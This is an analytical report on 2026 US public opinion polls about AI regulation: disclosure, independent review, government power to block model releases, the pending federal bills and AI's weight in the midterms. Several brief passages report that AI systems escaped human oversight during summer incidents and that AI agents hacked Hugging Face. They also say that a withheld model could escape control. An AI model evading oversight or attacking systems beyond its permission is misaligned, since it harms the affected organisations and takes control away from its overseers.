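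The University of Maryland's 2025 survey comes closer to measuring distrust. Its figures imply that at least 48% of respondents found the warning about federal officials' power and political bias convincing and still supported a government test. Many Americans evidently want the government to have such a power even though they worry about how it would be used.

Opinion of the AI companies is poor, but not unusually so. Verasight asked whether eight kinds of company do more good or more harm.

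| Type of company | More good than harm | About equal | More harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and financial institutions | 38% | 42% | 20% |
| Pharmaceutical | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Artificial intelligence | 27% | 37% | 37% |
| Oil and gas | 25% | 34% | 40% |
| Social media | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| Tobacco | 7% | 19% | 75% |

AI companies rate slightly above oil companies and well above social media companies, with 27% of respondents saying they do more good than harm. That is nearly twice the 15% who would give AI companies the final say on safety, so some people who think well of the industry must be unwilling to let it judge itself. The same could be said of drug companies, since many of their customers are satisfied but very few would abolish the regulator.

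### Arguments over blocking authority

A company keeps the revenue from a model it releases, but if the model helps somebody attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on other people. Fines do little to correct this when the maximum is $1 million, as in California, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe may seek more than any company could pay. With the power to block a release, the government can act before the harm occurs, even if the company is unwilling to hold the model back. This is roughly the reasoning of Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), which joined Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and more than a dozen other groups in a September letter to the Senate. The groups asked that the government, rather than AI companies, set binding and enforceable safety standards, and cited incidents that summer in which AI systems had escaped human oversight.

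In June, the government took a frontier model off the market in an afternoon without a law written for the purpose. This is another argument for a formal power, since officials can intervene even if Congress never creates one. Rozenshtein concluded that if the federal government intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* likewise cited the "ad hoc and wild swings" of federal policy as evidence that companies and allied governments need a more stable system. A new law alone wouldn't guarantee that stability. Unless Congress also limited the use of export controls, a future administration could bypass the new procedure by sending another letter.

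Opponents draw the opposite lesson from the same events. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, asks whether the government now has a kill switch to use whenever someone reports a flaw, given that all software has flaws. A worse danger is that the government could use this power against companies it dislikes. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The day after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated having thrown the company out of the building. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The order may have been an honest response to an alarming report, but a company in Anthropic's position could hardly be sure of that, and its rivals could conclude that staying on good terms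 with the White House would protect them more than making their models safer.

Some people who want stricter oversight were just as critical. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI regulation, called export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had, and denied that the order had improved safety. Blocking a model can itself reduce safety, because the people who defend computer networks use these systems to find flaws before attackers do. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days.

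Others thought Anthropic had little right to complain, because it had warned for months that models like Mythos were dangerous and had asked the government to act. Albergotti (2026) remarked in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that "the government was listening." That is a fair comment on the company's lobbying, but it is irrelevant to whether the order was correct.

Blocking a release also has limited effect. Chatham House points out that restricting models just before release doesn't slow the development of more powerful ones. A company can keep using a blocked model internally, where it could still escape control, be stolen, or help build its successor. Of the four catastrophic risks in Anthropic's framework, the power to block a release helps most against biological weapons and cyberattacks, which need an outside user, and much less against the other two.

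The objection about political misuse deserves the most weight because the June order provided a real example. But it applies mainly to a power without rules, so its strength depends on what rules a law would contain.

### Limits on the power

Anthropic's June framework sets out several, as options for lawmakers to combine and not as a finished plan. In the Anthropic version, a government agency would read the companies' published reports and the outside evaluations, and could act in only four situations:

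- The company hasn't completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator wasn't qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator didn't get enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working.

Only the last of these resembles the condition in Verasight's poll. Under the other three, the agency could act because nobody had properly checked a company's models, even if nobody had found them dangerous. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the fault, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

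The framework offers three protections against abuse. First, the agency might have to sue and let a court impose the remedy, though in an emergency it could act first, with the measure lapsing after a set period unless a court upheld it. Second, the agency might have to stick to the four listed grounds and not act on its own assessment of risk. Third, it would have to treat models of equal ability alike, and any company that felt wronged would have a fast route to judicial review.

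Court enforcement would have changed the events of June the most. The government could still have acted on the same Friday, but it would have had to give its reasons to a judge by a set deadline. The equal-treatment rule would have let Anthropic ask why rival models with similar abilities stayed on sale.

Limiting the grounds for blocking a release is a more doubtful protection against political misuse. Suppose government scientists discover that a model can help make a nerve agent, and the outside evaluator has missed it. The agency couldn't act on that finding unless it also showed that the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, which might not be true. Since the company hires the evaluator, it could choose a lenient one and leave the government powerless to block the release. A law that let the agency use its own evidence, but only before a judge, would guard against political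 misuse with less risk to safety.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that lawmakers had put forward by early December 2026. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

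| Bill | Sponsors | Stage | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Introduced 3 December | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft | Emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan's revision | Revised version of a July bill | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

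The MONITOR Act's date comes from Schiff's news release, which Targeted News Service carried. Maloy is a Republican and the other sponsors in the table are Democrats, but Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin led the FRONTIER Act when it first appeared. That version was meant to set uniform national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

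The SAFE AI Act is the narrowest match for the power in Verasight's question. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act's emergency authority as "targeted" and promises due process, neither of which the poll mentioned. A similar bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). People who supported blocking a system that poses "a risk" would presumably accept a power limited to serious and immediate risks, unless they thought it too weak.

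The MONITOR Act goes further than Verasight's question, which described the government stepping in after someone finds a risk. A company could release its model if nobody found one. Under a licensing law, the company has to wait for the regulator's approval. Hashim and colleagues consider this a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing. The 81% result doesn't show how many people would support licensing. Neither does the May poll of Republican voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which didn't clearly separate approval from review.

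The choice between these designs matters most if the regulator is short of staff. Writing about a similar proposal, Khan warns that a check before release is only as strong as the agency's ability to keep up with every frontier model. Khan thinks that with about five leading developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, but the government would have to hire and equip them. An overstretched agency might fail to notice a dangerous model in time under the SAFE AI Act, and under the MONITOR Act it would also delay safe models.

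## Support for AI rules in general, and when they carry a cost

Someone could support all three rules in Verasight's poll and still think the government already regulates AI enough, oppose a rule if it let China pull ahead, or not consider AI when voting. Other pollsters asked about each of these possibilities in 2026, and the answers didn't always match the support for individual rules.

### Whether there is too little regulation

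In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said it had done about the right amount, and 8% said it had done too much. The University of Pennsylvania centre surveyed 1,320 members of a probability panel between 16 June and 19 July, so its fieldwork overlapped with Verasight's. The margin of error is 3.5 points and, unlike Verasight's, is based on random selection.

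The 68% is 21 points below support for safety-test disclosure in Verasight's poll, but the two results are compatible. 30% of adults thought the government had done enough or too much, and 11% opposed disclosure. If both surveys describe the same public, at least 19% of adults supported making companies publish their test results even though they were content with the overall amount of regulation or wanted less.

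The parties differ by 22 points on the general question, compared with two points on disclosure. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Similar shares of Republicans (9%) and Democrats (8%) thought there was too much regulation, but 31% of Republicans thought the amount was about right, against 12% of Democrats. Respondents were judging the government's record under a Republican president, so some Republicans may have been defending the president more than AI policy.

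In February and March, 65% had said "too little". The rise of 2.5 points could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2. Most respondents took part both times, and among those 1,241 people the rise was 3.4 points, with an interval that also just includes zero. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain. Views on data centres and on regulation evidently don't move together, which matters later because most of the evidence on voting is about data centres.

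In the spring wave, Annenberg also asked who should make the rules, which Verasight's disclosure and review questions didn't cover. It found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% weren't sure. Democrats and Republicans both preferred the federal government by about three to one or more.

Far fewer people said "too little" in a poll by Noble Predictive Insights for the news service The Center Square. It surveyed 2,585 people from 1 to 4 June, and 45% of registered voters said there was too little government regulation of AI, 23% said about the right amount and 13% too much. The other 19% presumably had no opinion. Only 1% were unsure on this question in Annenberg's survey, but a third of the same panel chose "unsure" when asked about federal and state roles, so the centre probably didn't display that option here.

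Among people who gave an opinion, 56% (45 ÷ 81) said there was "too little" regulation in the Center Square poll and 69% (68 ÷ 98) did in Annenberg's. Unsure respondents therefore account for about nine points of the 23-point gap between the polls. The rest could come from the wording, the samples or the events of mid-June. In both polls, "too little" answers outnumbered "too much" answers by more than three to one.

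In April, Verasight asked how much regulation people wanted, without referring to how much already existed. Of 2,840 registered voters whom the firm had checked against voter files, 57% wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, 34% wanted some regulation and 9% wanted minimal regulation. Of the industries listed, only pharmaceuticals had a larger share wanting significant regulation. In total, 91% wanted either significant or some regulation of AI, close to the support for disclosure in June. The nine in ten who back a specific rule therefore probably include many people who would be satisfied with modest ones.

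Verasight also used the voter files to compare registered people who vote with those who don't. It found that 59% of those who had voted in the 2024 general election favored significant regulation, compared with 50% of those who hadn't. Support was highest, at 71%, among people who had voted in that year's primaries. Verasight concludes that polls of all adults may understate the pressure on politicians. That is plausible, since primary voters choose the candidates, but it assumes that they base their choice partly on AI.

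People can want the government to regulate AI and still want companies to do the safety work. In Verasight's April survey, 43% said the companies developing AI should be primarily responsible for its safety, 28% said the government and 26% an independent body. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that when Fox News asked voters about each group separately in May, 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility and 51% said the federal government should. In June, 15% would give AI companies the final say in a dispute, which is consistent with these results because a company can be responsible for making its AI safe without having the last word on whether it is.

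### Safety, speed and the race with China

Fox News also asked voters to choose whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest or promoting innovation, and they chose the public interest by 80% to 19%. Republicans (77%) were almost as likely as Democrats (83%) to choose it. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey together, interviewing 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file, most of them by phone. The wording made the public interest an easy choice, though, because few people will say that something should come before it, and anyone who believes that innovation serves the public had no way to say so.

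Age made more difference than party. Among voters under 30, 66% put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of those 65 and over. Young voters were also less likely to call federal action urgent (69% compared with 84%). Yet 74% of adults under 30 told Annenberg that the government had done too little, a share at least as high as in any older group. Young adults seem dissatisfied with the government's action so far but less willing than older adults to put protection ahead of new technology. They were also the least likely to support disclosure in Verasight's poll.

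In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Verasight mentioned no drawback in its question and found 89% support for independent review, a milder rule. The prospect of slower development therefore doesn't seem to deter many people, although the alarming events of the summer may have raised support by September and hidden some of the effect.

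But many respondents didn't see slower development as a cost. Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development, and 47% wanted them to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. For those 77%, the words "even if it slows down AI development" could have been a reason to say yes. A ban is less popular when voters can choose rules instead. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 21% chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's over mandatory standards.

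Losing ground to China is more clearly a cost, because most Americans want to stay ahead. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that in the same Quinnipiac survey, 81% said safety should come before innovation and 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important. At least 50% of the sample must have held both views, since the two shares add up to 150%.

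A 2025 Gallup survey, run with the Special Competitive Studies Project, found the same combination. In that survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, 9% wanted the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Vigers and Lall also reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Because the 80% and 79% must overlap, at least 59% held both views.

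Claims Journal noted that Quinnipiac's results don't show how people would rank safety against competition with China. An AP-NORC survey published in October comes closer, because it asked how important several goals should be for the government. About eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. About half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. People rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

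Some pollsters asked voters to weigh caution on AI against competition with China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in early April, and a majority preferred stricter regulation even when told it might give China the lead. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to manage the risks, while two in ten wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

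Support was lower in Iowa and Ohio in October, when the polling firm Inquire included the cost in the pro-safety answer. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 67% of likely voters in each state said the country should pass reasonable AI safety measures even if it was not always first in the global AI race. The alternative, putting innovation first with fewer rules, got 24% in Iowa and 26% in Ohio. Voters who chose safety in Inquire's poll had to accept that America might not always be first, whereas those who chose caution in Fox's poll could believe it was compatible with leadership, because the China rationale appeared only in the other answer. However, the word "reasonable" made Inquire's pro-safety answer easier to choose.

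Republicans were more closely divided on that choice, preferring safety measures by 50% to 39% in Iowa and 56% to 38% in Ohio. If about 200 respondents in each state were Republicans, the margin of error on each lead would be at least 13 points, so Republican opinion in Iowa could have been evenly split. Almost no other result in the year's polling on AI safety is that close to a tie. This suggests that Republicans' support for AI rules depends partly on not being asked to consider losing the race.

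In Verasight's June poll, 25% of respondents were very concerned about falling behind China in AI, while between 43% and 51% were very concerned about each of the other five dangers listed, including biological weapons. People can still want the United States to win the AI race without worrying much that it will lose. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 22% thought it was falling behind other countries in AI, while 46% thought it was keeping pace or moving ahead. The June result doesn't show how many people would accept falling behind in exchange for stricter rules.

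None of these questions mentioned a downside for the respondent personally. The downsides they did mention, slower innovation and a lost lead, affect the country, and a voter may never notice them. A rule could also make an AI service more expensive, delay a new model that people need for work, or take away one they already use, as happened to Fable 5's customers in June. People who accept slower development in general could feel differently about any of these effects, and the polls provide little evidence on whether they do.

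### AI as a reason to vote

Support for a rule doesn't necessarily decide how people vote. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI ranked last among 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who had been a prime target of the AI industry in a failed run for Congress. The organisation would presumably have liked AI to rank higher, which makes the result more believable.

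On the eve of the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that an AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. In April, 93% of the senior congressional aides surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) named inflation and the cost of living among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 6% named AI or data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about the dangers of AI, said in October that AI was not most Americans' top concern and shouldn't be, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

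Voters rate AI as much more important when asked about it alone than when they weigh it against other issues. In Fox's May poll, 77% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath reported that 81% of voters called it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. More than seven in ten voters in Iowa and Ohio said they would be more likely to back a Senate candidate who supported AI safety measures. But respondents can call AI regulation urgent without ranking it above anything else, and a loyal Republican can say "more likely" about a hypothetical candidate without intending to vote for a Democrat who fits the description.

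An issue can also move votes between parties only if the parties differ on it, or voters think they do. When Inquire asked voters which party they trusted more on AI, they split 43% to 43% in Iowa and favored Republicans 43% to 39% in Ohio, a lead within the margin of error. AP-NORC likewise found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage. Washington Post reporter Clara Ence Morse said in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* in August that neither party had settled on a position yet, so how liberal a politician was didn't help predict their position on AI.

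Data centres were the AI issue that did reach the campaign. An NPR analysis published by MPR News (2026) found that campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning them between January and early September, and that both parties were making largely the same case about tax breaks and electricity bills. In the exit polls of 3 November, data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most opponents of a local data centre backed Democrats. In Ohio, where data centres had been a campaign issue, opponents voted for the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won the Senate seat.

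This doesn't necessarily show that data centres changed how people voted. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were already hostile to data centres, so opponents would have leaned Democratic even if nobody had voted on the issue. Most Republicans who voted also opposed having a data centre nearby, but they still mainly voted Republican. The House vote as a whole followed the economy, inflation and people's own finances, according to the exit polls that CBS News (2026) published the next day.

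Even if data centres influenced some votes, that wouldn't show that safety rules did. A person can oppose a data centre because of noise, water use or electricity bills and have no view on testing frontier models. None of these exit-poll findings concerns disclosure, independent review or blocking authority. The public evidence from the midterms therefore fits the view that politicians risk little by supporting such rules but, so far, have little reason to expect voters to punish them for doing nothing.

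### Whether support held after the summer

Several AI-related events took place between Verasight's fieldwork and the election. In July, AI agents from OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive later promised to slow the development of its most advanced models, and on 29 September the White House announced its voluntary accord with AI companies. Public support for AI rules could have risen after the hack or fallen after the White House announcement.

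A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, which began the day after the announcement and ended on 5 October, found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI. According to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026), 57% of all voters thought the Trump administration wasn't taking the risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. 商傳媒 reported that only about a third of Republicans faulted the administration. Many Republicans therefore wanted stricter rules without blaming the president for the lack of them, which supports the idea that loyalty made them less critical when Annenberg asked about the government's record.

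The table lists the main polls in order of date.

| Poll | Dates | Who answered | Sponsor | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2025 | US adults, nationally representative sample | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | Keep safety and data-security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible | 80% to 9%, 11% unsure |
| Verasight | Published 20 April 2026 | 2,840 registered voters from its own panel, checked against voter files | Verasight | How much the government should regulate AI | 57% significantly, 34% some, 9% minimally |
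| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters, random sample from a voter file | Fox News | Whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first | 80% to 19% |
| The Center Square | 1–4 June 2026 | 2,585 people, results for registered voters | The Center Square | Too little, too much or about the right amount of regulation | 45% too little, 13% too much |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults, probability panel | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount | 68% too little, 8% too much |
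| Poll reported by Semafor | September 2026 | 1,502 registered voters | Alex Bores's new organisation | Which of 13 issues voters care about | AI last |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Quinnipiac University | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% to 9% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 30 September–5 October 2026 | Registered voters | Reuters | Stricter government regulation of AI | Democrats 80%, Republicans 61% |
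| Inquire | 19–22 October 2026 | 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio | Undisclosed | Safety measures even if the US isn't always first, or innovation first | 67% to 24% in Iowa, 67% to 26% in Ohio |

Of these surveys, only Annenberg's repeated a question about regulation, so its two waves make the fairest comparison over time, but the second ended in July. The shares who put safety first in the Gallup (80%), Fox (80%) and Quinnipiac (81%) polls are not a trend, because the polls differed. Gallup offered "unsure" and mentioned data security, Fox asked only registered voters and mentioned the public interest, and Quinnipiac polled after the summer's incidents. Still, in all three, about four in five people chose safety when pollsters set it against speed or innovation in broad terms.

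The gap between the 88% of Republicans who supported disclosure in June and the 61% who wanted stricter regulation in October is also not evidence of a decline, because the two questions were about different things. Annenberg's summer survey is a better comparison for the October figure because it also asked about regulation in general. Support among Democrats was 80% in both surveys, and support among Republicans was 58% in the summer and 61% in October. The questions and samples differed, so the close match is partly luck, but there is no sign that support fell. There is also little sign that the summer's incidents changed people's general attitude to AI. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

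Inquire's 67% calls for more caution, since Iowa and Ohio both voted for Trump in 2024 and the national figure could well be higher. Stanciuc points out that Inquire didn't disclose in its memo who paid for the poll. Inquire also used the memo to tell candidates that supporting safety measures would help them, a message that a paying client might have wanted to circulate.

No pollster appears to have repeated Verasight's three questions in the autumn, so the nearest evidence comes from polling on rules that resemble independent review. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent standards, and Inquire found 85% support in Iowa and 87% in Ohio for government safety testing before release. All ten proposals in Inquire's poll had at least 73% support in both states, including the least popular, which concerned chatbots' relationships with minors and instructions for self-harm.
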